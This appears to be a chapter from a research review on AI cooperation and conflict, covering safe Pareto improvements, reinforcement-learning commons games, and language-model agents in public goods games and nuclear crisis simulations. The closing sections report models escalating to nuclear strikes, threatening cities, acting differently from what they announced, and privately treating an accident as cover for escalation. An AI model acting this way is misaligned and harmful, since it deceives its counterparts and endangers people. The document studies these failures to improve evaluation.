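One response to incompatible commitments is to keep the demands but change what happens when they clash. Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer proposed safe Pareto improvements for people who let delegates bargain for them and cannot predict how the delegates will play. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Research* page defines these as changes to bargaining strategies that make all parties better off, whatever their original strategies were. Surrogate goals, which redirect threats towards something harmless, use the same idea.

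Suppose the two systems dividing a territory sign an agreement before they bargain. Each will make the demand it would have made anyway, but if both are firm, they will leave the territory empty instead of fighting over it, and each will get 0 rather than −100. Every other result stays the same. As long as the demands do not change, neither owner can lose by signing, so the owners don't have to agree on a fair division or predict how their systems will bargain.

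However, the demands might change under such an agreement. In a 2026 post, the centre lists three reasons why an agent might expect to do better without one, including the incentive to make higher demands. When two firm demands led to war, being firm was worthwhile only if the chance that the other side was firm was below about 13%. Now that two firm demands lead only to an empty territory, being firm is worthwhile if that chance is up to 40%.

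If both systems adjust to this and settle into the equilibrium in which each chooses at random, each is firm 40% of the time and their demands clash in 16% of cases, up from less than 2% before the agreement. Each system's average payoff falls from about 47 to 42, so an agreement meant to help both leaves them worse off by their own standards. It is still a great improvement for anyone who mainly wants to prevent war, since there are no wars.

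A second obstacle is signalling. A system may refuse the agreement to look aggressive, hoping the other side will give way. The centre calls the third obstacle the selection problem. There are many possible ways to avoid a war, and some favour one party over the other, so the parties can disagree about which to use. The party with less need of the territory might prefer to leave it empty, while the other might prefer to share it under costly supervision.

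The centre's post also discusses when each obstacle can be blocked. To block the first, for example, a system might promise to accept the empty territory only if the agreement had not led the other to raise its demand. It would need to check this, which would be easier for a program that reads the other's code than for a government that has to guess at another's motives.

DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025) study programs that can renegotiate after their first demands clash. They show that, under mild assumptions about the parties' beliefs, each party always prefers a program that is willing to renegotiate, and prefers to do so at least until it gets the lowest payoff it could have in any efficient outcome. In the example, if the territory can only be split 70/30, 50/50 or 30/70, that payoff is 30. Two firm systems would then get at least 30 each instead of −100, without having to choose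 a particular settlement in advance. This partly answers the selection problem, but it guarantees nothing above that minimum.

### Whether bargainers play an equilibrium

The calculation in which the agreement backfired assumes that the systems play an equilibrium, so each has correct expectations about how often the other is firm. Another of the centre's 2026 posts argues that this assumption is confused and hinders research on safe Pareto improvements. It recommends asking what an agent could reasonably believe about the others, and which choice has the best expected consequences given those beliefs.

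The criticism matters because two separately trained systems that meet for the first time have no obvious way to form matching expectations. If each still stood firm 13% of the time after the agreement, their average payoff would rise from about 47 to 49. Whether the agreement helps therefore depends on how much bolder each system expects the other to become, and an equilibrium calculation assumes an answer.

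If the criticism is right, it also affects arguments on both sides of the wider dispute. The finding that a worse crash reduces drivers' average losses in Chicken depends on the same assumption, so it would offer less reassurance about war. The 3% chance that ten countries build their warning system and the ten-year stand-off in Fearon's model also depend on it. However, a model that allows any belief can justify almost any demand, so researchers who give up equilibrium have to defend whatever limits on belief they put in its place.

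The Center on Long-Term Risk has begun to turn the idea into policies for AI companies. According to its *Annual Review & Fundraiser 2025* (2025), it plans to develop its drafts into concrete requests in 2026, with advice from contacts at the companies. It has also studied when efforts to promote safe Pareto improvements might undermine them. In the example, this could happen if a developer announced that its systems would always accept the empty territory, because rivals would learn that a firm demand no longer risked war.

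## What average return shows and hides in multi-agent reinforcement learning

The arguments so far rest mostly on models that a person can solve on paper. Researchers have also trained programs by trial and error in mixed-motive games, many of which involve collecting apples. They usually summarize the results as an average return. This measure is good at detecting free-riding, which lowers the group's return in nearly every episode, but much worse at detecting the events that lead to war or to executed threats.

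### Apples, beams and a polluted river

To tell peaceful agents from aggressive ones in the Gathering game, Leibo and colleagues counted how often an agent fired its beam while both agents were in play. In their second game, Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When one touches the prey, every wolf nearby gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Defecting in Wolfpack means hunting alone.

Both games could come out as a Prisoner's Dilemma when reduced to payoff tables, yet agents with larger neural networks became more aggressive in Gathering and more cooperative in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that hitting a moving rival takes more skill than picking apples, and hunting as a pair takes more skill than hunting alone. In both games, the more capable agents did more of whichever behaviour was harder to learn, which is some evidence against the hope that more capable systems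 will automatically cooperate.

In *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of common-pool resource appropriation*, Perolat, Beattie and colleagues (2017) put a group of agents in a shared orchard. At each step, an empty spot has a 10% chance of growing a new apple if more than four apples are nearby, a 1% chance if one or two are, and no chance if none are. A patch that the agents strip bare therefore stays bare until the episode ends after 1,000 steps. An agent can fire a beam that removes another agent for 25 steps, which doesn't directly change either agent's reward.

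Training went through three phases. For about 900 episodes, the agents wandered, picked apples when they came across them, and learned not to use the beam. Then they became good at harvesting and depleted the orchard. At the worst point, no apples were left about halfway through the episode, and the agents collected less than half as many as when they had acted at random. From around episode 1,500, the harvest recovered because the agents had learned to shoot each other with the beam. Some of them were always out of play, which gave the apples time to regrow.

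In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) trained groups of five agents on two games that later researchers have often reused. Harvest is an orchard much like Perolat's. In Cleanup, apples grow only if the agents keep a river clean, and an agent cannot clean and pick apples at the same time. The river starts with slightly too much waste for apples to grow, so if nobody cleans, nobody gets anything. In both games an agent can fine another, which takes 50 points from the target and 1 from the agent imposing the fine. An apple is worth 1 point.

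Ordinary learning agents did badly at both games. Hughes and colleagues then changed the agents' rewards, using a model of fairness from economics. Some agents lost reward when they were ahead of the others, which the researchers liken to guilt, and some lost reward when they were behind, which the researchers liken to envy. In Cleanup, five guilty agents reached a high collective return, with two of them doing most of the cleaning. In Harvest, a single envious agent could save the orchard by fining agents that took too much. But each fine lowered the group's return by as much as 51 apples, and Hughes and colleagues call the result grossly inefficient.

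The envy that protected the commons also led to spite. In a small game for two players in separate rooms, envious agents pressed a button that removed the richer player's remaining apples, although they gained nothing by it. Clifton lists this kind of spite among the causes of conflict.

### Four measures instead of one

Perolat and colleagues argue that no single number can track the state of a group with mixed motives, and they propose four measures. Here *N* is the number of agents, *T* is the number of steps in an episode, and *Rᵢ* is the total reward of agent *i*. They average each measure over episodes.

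- **Efficiency:** *U* = (*R*₁ + … + *Rₙ*) / *T*
- **Equality:** *E* = 1 − Σᵢ Σⱼ |*Rᵢ* − *Rⱼ*| / (2*N* Σᵢ *Rᵢ*)
- **Sustainability:** *S* = (*t*₁ + … + *tₙ*) / *N*, where *tᵢ* is the average step at which agent *i* collects a reward
- **Peace:** *P* = (*NT* − *D*) / *T*, where *D* is the number of steps that agents spend removed from the game, added up over all agents

Efficiency is average return on a different scale. Equality is 1 if all agents earn the same and 0.2 if one of five agents earns everything. In an episode of 1,000 steps, sustainability is about 500 if the agents harvest steadily throughout, and about 100 if they harvest steadily until the resource runs out at step 200. Peace is the average number of agents in play. With twelve agents in the same episode, it is 12 if no one is hit and 9.5 if there are a hundred hits, each removing an agent for 25 steps.

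In the third phase of the orchard experiment, efficiency and sustainability recovered to slightly above their starting levels while peace kept falling. Someone looking only at the return would have seen the group do worse for a while and then recover. When Perolat and colleagues repeated the experiment without the beam, the agents often ran out of apples before the end of the episode.

In another version of the experiment, only one of the twelve agents had the beam. That agent took over a corner of the map, kept the others out and harvested its territory sustainably, while the other eleven mostly stripped the rest. When all the agents had beams and the map had walled regions with a single entrance, whoever first learned to guard a region could keep most of the apples for a long time. Fighting solved the commons problem in this experiment, so the peace measure records the fighting that prevented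 losses, not the losses themselves.

### Why free-riding shows up in the average

If five agents never clean the river in Cleanup, they earn nothing in any episode, so a researcher needs only a few episodes to see the failure. In the simulated lake, selfish fishers likewise end up with 20 tons each instead of 120 every time they play.

An average return needs something to compare it with. A return of 20 looks fine to someone who doesn't know that 120 was possible. Researchers can get a reference figure by training the agents on a shared reward, or by giving one agent the whole map, as Perolat and colleagues did. Their lone agent learned to harvest sustainably, which showed that the collapse with several agents came from the presence of the others.

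An average also doesn't show how the work was divided. In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025), agents trained on the group's total reward in a four-player version of Cleanup. One learned to monopolise the apples, and another spent most of its time cleaning. By the usual definition, no agent was failing to cooperate, but an agent trained on its own reward would not have taken on the cleaning role.

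### How recent papers score cooperation

Papers from 2025 and 2026 commonly report something besides the average, often how evenly the agents share the proceeds. Mohamed, Kotamreddy and Jose (2026), in *Self-Referenced Social Preferences*, found that the most productive set-ups often left one agent with almost nothing. They therefore also report the worst-off agent's return and choose between set-ups partly by Nash welfare, which depends on the product of the agents' returns. Returns of 25 and 1 have a higher total than returns of 10 and 10 (26 against 20) but a lower product (25 against 100).

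Other measures track the work agents do or the resource they share. Guo, Shi and colleagues (2025) argue that return alone cannot capture how agents behave, so *SocialJax*, their set of nine fast simulated environments, gives each environment its own measure of cooperation. In Clean Up it is the number of river tiles that agents clean, and in Commons Harvest it is the number of apples left on the map. *OpenSocialJax* (2026) calculates an effective number of cleaners, 1/Σᵢ *sᵢ*², where *sᵢ* is agent *i*'s share of the cleaning. Two agents who split the job evenly count as 2, but if one does 80% and the other 20%, they count as about 1.5.

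*Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2026) has language models write the programs that play Gathering and Cleanup, and scores the programs on Perolat's four measures. *Discovering Cooperative Pipelines* (2026) takes a similar approach and adds the return of the worst-off agent as a measure. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) measures how often agents zap each other and how long the apples last.

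Nearly all of these added metrics measure how rewards are divided, who does the work and what happens to the resource, so they are good for studying free-riding and unfair division. Peace and the count of zaps come closest to measuring conflict, but they record only the shots agents fire, in environments where a shot does little harm.

### Partners who trained apart

Agents that learn together get used to each other, so testing them with the same partners (self-play) gives them an easy test. Stastny and colleagues also ran cross-play tests, which paired agents from separate training runs. Their four environments distinguish the temptation to cheat from disagreement over terms.

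| Environment | Can an agent gain by cheating? | Do agents prefer different efficient outcomes? | Payoffs if cooperation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma | Yes | No | −3, −3 |
| Repeated concert game | No | Yes | 0, 0 |
| Coin Game | Yes | No | 0, 0 |
| Asymmetric Coin Game | Yes | Yes | 0, 0 |

In the concert game, the players get 4 and 1 if both choose Bach, and 2 each if both choose Stravinsky. In the ordinary Coin Game, each player gets 1 point for picking up any coin but loses 2 when the other player takes a coin of the first player's colour. In the asymmetric version, also a grid world, the shared coin favours one agent.

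Suppose one company trains a pair of agents that learns to choose Bach, and another company's pair learns to choose Stravinsky. The first pair's returns total 5 and the second's total 4, so both companies' systems appear cooperative in self-play. But if an agent from one company meets an agent from the other, they go to different concerts and their returns total 0, an outcome that the average return in self-play does not reveal.

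To compare environments, Stastny and colleagues use a normalised score. For a group of welfare functions, which are formulas for how good an outcome is overall, it is the largest value of

(*w*(outcome) − *w*(failure)) / (*w*(best outcome) − *w*(failure))

over the functions *w* in the group. The score is 1 for an outcome that is best by any one of these functions, and 0 for one that is no better than failure. Bach and Stravinsky can therefore both score 1. This avoids the need to decide which is fairer, so a low score means that the agents have left gains on the table by every standard considered.

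One kind of learning agent takes into account how its own behaviour affects what its partner learns. The other resembles tit-for-tat: it cooperates according to some welfare function and punishes a partner that it classifies as cheating. In the Prisoner's Dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, agents generally cooperated with partners they had not encountered before. In the other two games, they did slightly worse with unfamiliar partners that followed the same welfare function, and far worse with partners that followed a different one.

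In the asymmetric Coin Game, the tit-for-tat agents' scores depended heavily on which agents were paired. Some agents aimed for the largest total, and some for a total with a penalty for inequality. Flexible agents could switch to the other aim if they noticed a partner following it.

| First agent's aim | Second agent aims for the total | Second agent aims for equality | Second agent is flexible |
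|---|---|---|---|
| **Total** | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| **Equality** | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| **Flexible** | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The score is 0.12 when the agent in the first position seeks the highest total and the agent in the second seeks equality, but 0.92 when they swap positions. This is probably because the shared coin favours one position, so the conflict over compensation arises only when the equality-seeking agent is in the other.

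These results show that separately trained agents can fail to agree, but not how often real companies' agents would, because the researchers chose the aims that clashed. They also tuned the training to produce good results in self-play and discarded some runs, such as those in the concert game where agents meant to maximize the total payoff had learned the egalitarian outcome. The damage was also limited, since agents that fail to agree in the concert game or the asymmetric Coin Game end up with about zero. They miss out on a gain but don't suffer losses like those of a war.

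Tests with new partners are now fairly common. Guo and colleagues describe Melting Pot, an earlier benchmark, as a measure of how agents cope with unfamiliar partners, and *Generalizable Agent Modeling for Agent Collaboration-Competition Adaptation with Multi-Retrieval and Dynamic Generation* (2025) explains that learners in Melting Pot meet agents with fixed, previously trained behaviour. In *Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (2025), which deals with purely cooperative games, partners come from the same algorithm with different random starting points. In the asymmetric Coin Game, that kind of test would mostly have produced scores of 0.82 and 0.95 and missed the 0.12. The partners have to differ in what they regard as fair as well as in their random starting points.

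### Crashes too rare to sample

In a game of Chicken where each driver loses 1,000 in a crash, drivers in equilibrium crash about once in a million meetings. If a researcher tests two such agents for *n* episodes, the chance of seeing no crash is (1 − 0.000001)ⁿ, which falls to 5% only when *n* is about 3 million.

Few experiments run for that long. Leibo and colleagues trained their Gathering agents for 40 million steps, or 40,000 episodes of 1,000 steps, and a test of that length would have a 4% chance of including such a crash. Guo and colleagues report software that trains agents at least 50 times as fast as an older system. Even so, it would take 3 million episodes to have a good chance of seeing at least one crash, and roughly 100 million to estimate the crash rate to within about 10%.

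The average from a short test is also unlikely to be close to the true value. The true expected loss from crashes is 0.001 per driver per meeting. A test of 10,000 episodes has a 99% chance of containing no crashes, which gives a measured loss of 0. Otherwise, it will almost always contain a single crash, which gives a measured loss of 0.1, a hundred times too high.

Extreme recklessness is easy to detect. If each driver dares one time in ten, they crash once in a hundred meetings, and the average return collapses. Milder recklessness is harder. Drivers who each dare one time in a hundred do so ten times as often as they would at equilibrium, and their expected loss from crashes is a hundred times larger. But they crash on average only once in 10,000 meetings, so a test of 10,000 episodes has a 37% chance of including no crash.

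Learning agents have the same difficulty as the researcher, since they learn to avoid crashes only by experiencing them. Until they crash, daring seems to gain or lose them a point, and they have no sign of the possible loss of 1,000. In a simulation, agents can crash many times and learn to be cautious, but real systems might not get another chance after the first crash.

### Threats that nobody carries out

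A threat that always works does not lower the group's average return. If one driver in Chicken always dares and the other always swerves, their payoffs are 1 and −1, which average 0, the same as when both swerve. Extortion also leaves the average unchanged if the victim always pays, because the money only moves from one agent to another.

Perolat's other measures do only a little better. Equality would fall if the same agent gained every time, but it also falls when one agent is simply better at finding apples. Because an agent that everyone fears never has to fire, an orchard where one agent has frightened the rest into a corner could get a perfect score for peace.

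*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026) gives an example of how average return can hide extortion. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, agents that trained against a partner able to adapt during the game learned to extort it. When two of these extorters met and continued to learn, their attempts to exploit each other pushed both towards cooperation. This is encouraging, and suggests that pressure can sometimes lead to a decent settlement. But two agents that reach mutual cooperation this way earn the same as two that never learned to extort. Their scores against each other do not show how they would treat a partner that neither adapts nor gives in, which is the worrying case.

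### Worlds with little to destroy

Average return can fall only as far as the game allows. In Perolat's orchard, an agent that is hit loses 25 of the episode's 1,000 steps, or 2.5%. In the bargaining game that *Conservative Equilibrium Discovery in Offline Game-Theoretic Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses, two players have ten rounds to divide some items, and both get zero if they fail. Stastny and colleagues replaced the usual punishment in their tit-for-tat agents with one that minimizes the partner's reward, but in the asymmetric Coin Game this could at most prevent the partner from collecting coins.

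Some games allow more harmful outcomes. Harvest's fine is still used, for example in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* (2026), and an agent that collects fewer than 50 apples and is then fined ends up with a return below zero. *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a benchmark for language models, adapts a board game about war. Its researchers built a version in which two players border the same neutral province, and either player can have it in an efficient equilibrium. The players can therefore fail to agree on who gets it, in a game that also has armies.

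To tell destruction from a forgone gain, a researcher also needs a baseline with no interaction. The nearest equivalent in bargaining theory is the disagreement payoff, and *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) notes that designers have to specify it and usually leave it implicit. For an orchard, running one agent alone would supply the baseline. If an agent earns 100 alone and 60 alongside others, the other agents have made it worse off. Without the solo run, an average of 60 could equally be a modest success.

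Resets hide a further part of the loss, because the apples grow back and the players return after each episode. Suppose a group receives a reward of 100 per episode, with a 1% chance in each episode of a disaster that reduces the reward to 0. Over 1,000 episodes with resets, the expected average is 99. If the disaster were permanent and all later rewards were also 0, the expected average would be about 10. A game that resets can't show this difference because it never generates the rewards that would follow a permanent disaster.

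This flaw extends beyond war. Average return also understates the worst kind of free-riding failure, because an orchard that regrows between episodes makes overharvesting look less harmful than it would be in a real fishery. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) argues more broadly that resets remove the pressure that produces social structure, and it proposes training agents in games where reputations persist. Mohamed and colleagues take a small step in this direction with a ledger that lets agents remember from one episode to the next who has been ahead. As a result, the agents in one game shared a burdensome job that had always fallen to the same ones.

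Average return also covers only the agents in the game. Cleanup doesn't include people living downstream of its polluted river, and a simulated war leaves out harm to civilians unless a designer adds them and assigns a number to their losses.

### Is the average to blame?

Someone who works with these games could fairly object that expected return captures all of this. If using a devastating weapon in the game carries a large negative reward, and the test runs long enough for an agent to use it, the average will fall. In Harvest, for example, when envious agents fined the others, the collective return rose by less than the number of apples they ate, because the return included the fines. On this view, researchers should build better environments and sample them more thoroughly, but keep using the average.

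Much of that is right. Rare crashes are a sampling problem, and the absence of weapons and bystanders is a problem of environment design. The score of an apple game could not show a war, but that is not evidence that wars are likely. Low crash rates may be the result of careful agents, and in Chicken the equilibrium loss does shrink as a crash gets worse.

Better sampling cannot remove all the uncertainty, however. An expected return is an average over partners as well as episodes, and nobody knows which systems a deployed agent will meet. In the asymmetric Coin Game, an agent that seeks the highest total reward is excellent or useless depending on how many of its partners seek equal rewards. When a threat succeeds, it is not carried out, so the expected return is correct for the current partners. The danger is an encounter in which the threat fails, and a longer run with the same partners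 will not produce one.

People can also disagree about averaging itself, because it lets many small gains make up for one disaster. That is acceptable to someone who cares about expected value, but not to someone who thinks no gain can compensate for some losses. The designer has to decide how many apples would offset a war before average return can reflect how bad the war is.

### Tests for what the average misses

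The simplest addition is a cross-play table, with one row and one column for each separately trained agent. With one agent from each of ten developers, the table would have 10 self-play results and 90 results for agents from different developers, counting each pair twice because it can matter who plays which role. Researchers should publish the whole table, because its average can hide how each pair did. In the concert example, the four entries are 5, 4, 0 and 0, and no pair scores the average of 2.25.

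A worst-partner score is an agent's result with the partner that suits it least. In the asymmetric Coin Game, equality-seeking agents average 0.80 over both positions and all three kinds of partner, and flexible agents average 0.87, but their worst results are 0.12 and 0.69. However, an agent can improve its worst result by giving in to everybody. Stastny and colleagues found that a flexible agent ends up following the rules of any partner that refuses to compromise. A worst-partner score should therefore appear next to the agent's own payoff, so that readers don't mistake giving in for skill.

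Researchers can account for rare disasters with expected shortfall, a measure from finance that averages only the worst outcomes. Suppose that over 10,000 episodes one system loses 1,000 in each of ten episodes and earns 10 in each of the rest. Its average is about 9. A more cautious system earns 8 every time. The first system has the higher average, but over its worst 1% of episodes it loses 91 on average, while the second still earns 8. Expected shortfall doesn't account for crashes that never occur in testing.

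Researchers can instead measure how often each driver dares. If each does so once in a thousand meetings, about 3,000 episodes give a 95% chance of seeing a given driver dare, while the same chance of seeing a crash takes about 3 million. Multiplying the two drivers' frequencies gives the crash rate if they dare independently. If both have learned to dare in the same circumstances, perhaps because they trained on similar data, the real rate could be as high as one in a thousand. A safer method is to start some episodes with the cars already close to each other, and to measure separately how often ordinary play leads to that position and how often it ends in a crash from there.

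To test for threats, researchers can instead pair the agent with a scripted partner that refuses every demand. They can then see whether the agent drops the demand, walks away or accepts a loss to harm the partner, and measure how far each party falls below its no-interaction baseline. The extortion experiment described above already paired some of its agents with fixed strategies, so adding a partner that always refuses would be a small change. Researchers can also remove the weapon and retrain the agents. If no agent was firing the beam but the apples end up divided differently without it, the beam was probably working as a threat.

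A staged refusal tests only the demands that the researcher thinks of, and an agent that backs down over apples may not back down over something it values more. If the game offers no way to do serious harm, researchers cannot learn whether the agent would do it.

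## How language-model agents behave in commons games and crisis simulations

The agents in the apple orchards learned all their behavior from rewards in one small world, but a language model starts a game with habits from its training on human writing, much of it about cooperation, bargaining and war. Researchers describe a situation in words, ask the model to choose an action, update the situation and ask again. An average score shows these agents' failures in commons and public goods games, but in crisis simulations the average can be the same whether or not any agent fires a nuclear weapon.

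### Fisheries and public goods

In an early commons game for language-model agents, part of a set of tests called GovSim, Piatti and colleagues simulated a lake. According to Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues' summary of the results, smaller language models consistently emptied the shared resource despite good intentions. This is immediately clear from the average catch.

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues then tested whether models would contribute to a common pool, using the seven-player public goods game described earlier. At the start of each of the fifteen rounds, every player joined one of two groups, each with its own pool. Players received 20 tokens that they could contribute and another 20 that they could keep. In one group, members could also spend the second 20 on punishment or on rewards, which gave another member one token for each token spent. The players could not talk, and their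 labels changed every round, so nobody could build a reputation. The prompts explained the rules without suggesting a goal.

Each player ended a round with 40 tokens if nobody contributed or punished, and with 52 if everybody contributed everything. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B contributed 18.71 of its 20 tokens on average, slightly more than the 18.3 that people gave in the experiment on which the game is based. OpenAI's o1-mini, a reasoning model trained to work through a problem at length before answering, contributed 5.39 on average and gave five tokens or fewer in 69% of its choices.

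One o1-mini agent stopped cooperating after being punished, according to its written explanations. In the first round it joined the group with sanctions and gave 10 tokens, but other members punished it so heavily that it reported a payoff of about −11. In the next round it moved to the group without sanctions and gave nothing, explaining that this maximised its own payoff. Punishment had driven it away from the agents who might have got it to contribute. Even with higher returns, o1-mini contributed little, giving only 1.43 tokens when the researchers raised the multiplier from 1.6 to 2.5, though they ran that version only once.

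The difference may not be due to reasoning. All the reasoning models in the study came from OpenAI, and the tests took place in early 2025. One of them, o3-mini at its medium setting, always gave more than five tokens and averaged about 11. The results are good evidence that capable models can free-ride without being told to be selfish, but weaker evidence that reasoning causes it.

### Punishment that costs more than free-riding

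In the same study, o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting contributed 12.57 tokens on average, more than twice as much as o1-mini. Yet it earned only 36.95 a round, less than the 40 that seven players would each have earned by contributing nothing and leaving each other alone.

Free-riding cannot explain this. Each contributed token becomes 1.6 tokens in the pool, so it adds 0.6 to the group's total. With average contributions of 12.57, players should have earned 40 + 0.6 × 12.57, or about 47.5, on average. Rewards don't change the average, because they only move tokens between players. Punishment takes one token from the punisher and three from the target, so it destroys four. It is the only move that can bring the group's average below 40.

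The missing 10.6 tokens therefore correspond to about 2.6 punishment tokens per player per round. The table shows the same calculation for some of the other models. The researchers published the contributions and actual payoffs, and the other two columns are calculated from the rules.

| Model | Average contribution | Payoff without punishment | Actual payoff | Implied punishment tokens per player per round |
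|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.71 | 48.2 | 48.07 | close to 0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.71 | 51.2 | 46.83 | 1.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.88 | 48.9 | 41.40 | 1.9 |
| o1-mini | 5.39 | 43.2 | 39.83 | 0.9 |
| o3-mini, highest setting | 12.57 | 47.5 | 36.95 | 2.6 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also report the ratio of punishments to rewards, which can be compared with these figures. GPT-4o's ratio was 0.00, which fits a model that lost almost nothing. Llama's was 0.06, which at 1.1 punishment tokens a round implies that each player also gave about 18 reward tokens. That is just possible, since each had 20 to spend. The ratio for o3-mini was 0.88, the highest of any model. Punishment very probably explains o3-mini's result, although that result comes from a single run of fifteen rounds because the model was expensive to test.

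The players were therefore worse off, on average, than if the common pool had never existed, because they harmed each other. This is a small case of mutual destruction in a game designed to study free-riding. Free-riding may also have started it, since o3-mini players gave five tokens or fewer in about 30% of their choices, which gave the others a reason to punish. Punishment does not always lead to mutual destruction. People in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded, and by the end most had joined the group with sanctions and were contributing nearly everything.

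Comparing o3-mini's average payoff with the 40-token baseline shows that the model failed. Its average contribution would not show this, because it was much higher than o1-mini's. GPT-4o-mini's losses are harder to see because its payoff of 41.40 looks like a modest success, even though punishment destroyed about 7.5 tokens per player in every round.

### Hundreds of users sharing one resource

Large groups of language-model agents are hard to test when researchers must query a model for every player's every move. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) instead had models write each strategy once, first in words and then as a short computer program, and let the programs play. They used Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, smaller models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Half of the prompts asked for a strategy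 that served the group and half for a selfish one. The resulting 9,216 programs played in groups of up to 256 for twenty rounds. Each program received only the number of players who had cooperated in the previous round, so none could identify or punish a particular free-rider.

In one of the three games, users draw on a resource such as a forest, each taking either a modest share or twice as much. If all take the modest share, half remains and the stock grows back completely. If all take double from a full stock, nothing remains to grow back. The rules show why large groups are in more danger. In a group of four, one user who takes double leaves 16% less for the next round. In a group of 256, one such user leaves 0.2% less and bears only a 256th of that loss.

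Groups using strategies from a single model did substantially better with some models than with others. Gemini's strategies differed least between selfish and public-spirited instructions, so a user who asks it to be considerate may get an assistant that behaves much like a selfish one. Willis and colleagues then simulated 512 users who could see another user's model, instruction and earnings, and who tended to copy those who earned more. In larger groups, the population converged on mostly selfish strategies and low total rewards.

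In this simulation, the group can do badly even if no user is hostile or mistaken, but the users have no way to agree on rules or enforce them. The researchers present the simulation as describing where imitation leads, and they don't predict how fast it would happen. Something similar has already happened on a small scale, when programs competing to download training data for language models overloaded some small code-hosting websites and took them offline. The programs' operators had nothing to gain from the outages.

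The study measures failure by the group's total reward, rescaled so that the worst possible total is 0 and the best is 1. This measure reveals free-riding well, but its zero point can be misleading. In another of the three games, the group avoids a disaster if at least half its members contribute. The total is lowest when the group falls one contributor short, because 127 of the 256 members have then contributed without preventing the disaster. Under the game's rules, a group in which nobody contributes suffers the same disaster but scores about 0.25.

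### Nuclear crises between rival models

In an early, smaller war simulation, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had language models lead invented nations. Most of the models escalated, often suddenly and unpredictably, and in rare cases an arms race ended in nuclear use, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026). Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in an imagined crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive than the experts.

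In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play against each other as leaders of two invented nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, so 18 of the 21 games were a form of cross-play between models from different developers.

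In every turn, each side assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what it intended to do, and chose an action. Both sides chose at the same time, and their actions did not have to match their announcements. They had 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and population centres. The side that escalated further generally gained territory, and a large enough lead ended the game. Payne also added accidents. When a side chose a nuclear-level action, the simulation had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with a more severe one. Only that side knew the change was an accident.

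Opponents de-escalated after only 25% of the 268 actions at the nuclear level, which ranged from hints about nuclear weapons to their use, and Payne found that they typically escalated in turn. The rate of de-escalation fell to 18% for nuclear strikes and more severe actions. Eight of the 30 options involved giving something up, from a symbolic concession to surrender, and no model chose any of them. The mildest choice any model made was to return all forces to their starting positions, which accounted for about 7% of actions.

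The models' announcements did not reliably predict their actions. Claude did what it had announced in 84% of its low-level actions, but in the middle of the escalation ladder, where nuclear threats begin, it went further than announced 70% of the time. Gemini's actions matched its announcements only half the time. A model that had an accident could have explained it in a public statement, but the transcripts include some private reasoning about using the accident instead. In one case, Claude noted that its rival might mistake an accidental escalation for part of a deliberate strategy, which would provide cover for the next step.

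Self-play was a misleading guide to how far games between different models would escalate. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played a scenario about keeping allies loyal, neither went beyond hinting at nuclear weapons in 40 turns. When GPT-5.2 played Claude in the same scenario, the game reached a nuclear attack on a military base in the enemy's homeland. The game between Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy major cities.

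GPT-5.2's results against other models also depended on deadlines. It lost all four games without an explicit deadline and won six of the eight with one. In one game with a deadline, GPT-5.2 behaved with restraint for 18 turns, and Gemini cited GPT-5.2's record of empty threats when predicting its next move. GPT-5.2 then chose a campaign of several tactical nuclear strikes, which it described as "controlled" and limited to military targets, but an accident turned the campaign into an all-out strategic attack.

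### Why the average misses the destruction

Every game in the tournament had a winner, and one side's territorial gain was always the other's loss, so the two sides averaged half a win each and no net change in territory in all 21 games. Claude won eight of its twelve games against other models, GPT-5.2 won six and Gemini four. These win counts don't reflect nuclear use, though 20 of the 21 games crossed the threshold that Payne uses for it.

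The scores also leave out a threat that came close to the extortion discussed earlier. On the last turn of a game about mineral deposits, Gemini threatened to launch a full nuclear attack on GPT-5.2's population centres unless GPT-5.2 ceased all operations. None of the games about minerals ended in strategic nuclear war, so a count of destroyed cities would miss the threat too.

In Payne's game, a nuclear strike wore down the forces on both sides but carried no separate penalty for deaths. Adding a penalty for each strike would include the destruction in the average, but it might also change how the models behave.

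### What counts as using a nuclear weapon

Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of games, meaning that at least one side reached 450 or higher on a scale that runs to 1,000, where 450 is a tactical nuclear strike on a military target. By the same threshold, Claude used nuclear weapons in 86% of its games, Gemini in 79% and GPT-5.2 in 64%.

Two of the options above 450 are threats. At 850 a state targets major cities and demands surrender, and at 950 it prepares a strategic strike and offers a last chance. Payne mentions three times when a state made such a threat before either side had used a tactical weapon, so the territorial effects of nuclear war did not apply. The count can therefore include a game in which a model went straight to threatening cities. Accidents can also raise an action above 450. The highest option, an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres, occurred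 three times. Only Gemini chose it deliberately, while GPT-5.2 reached it twice through accidents after choosing 950 and 725.

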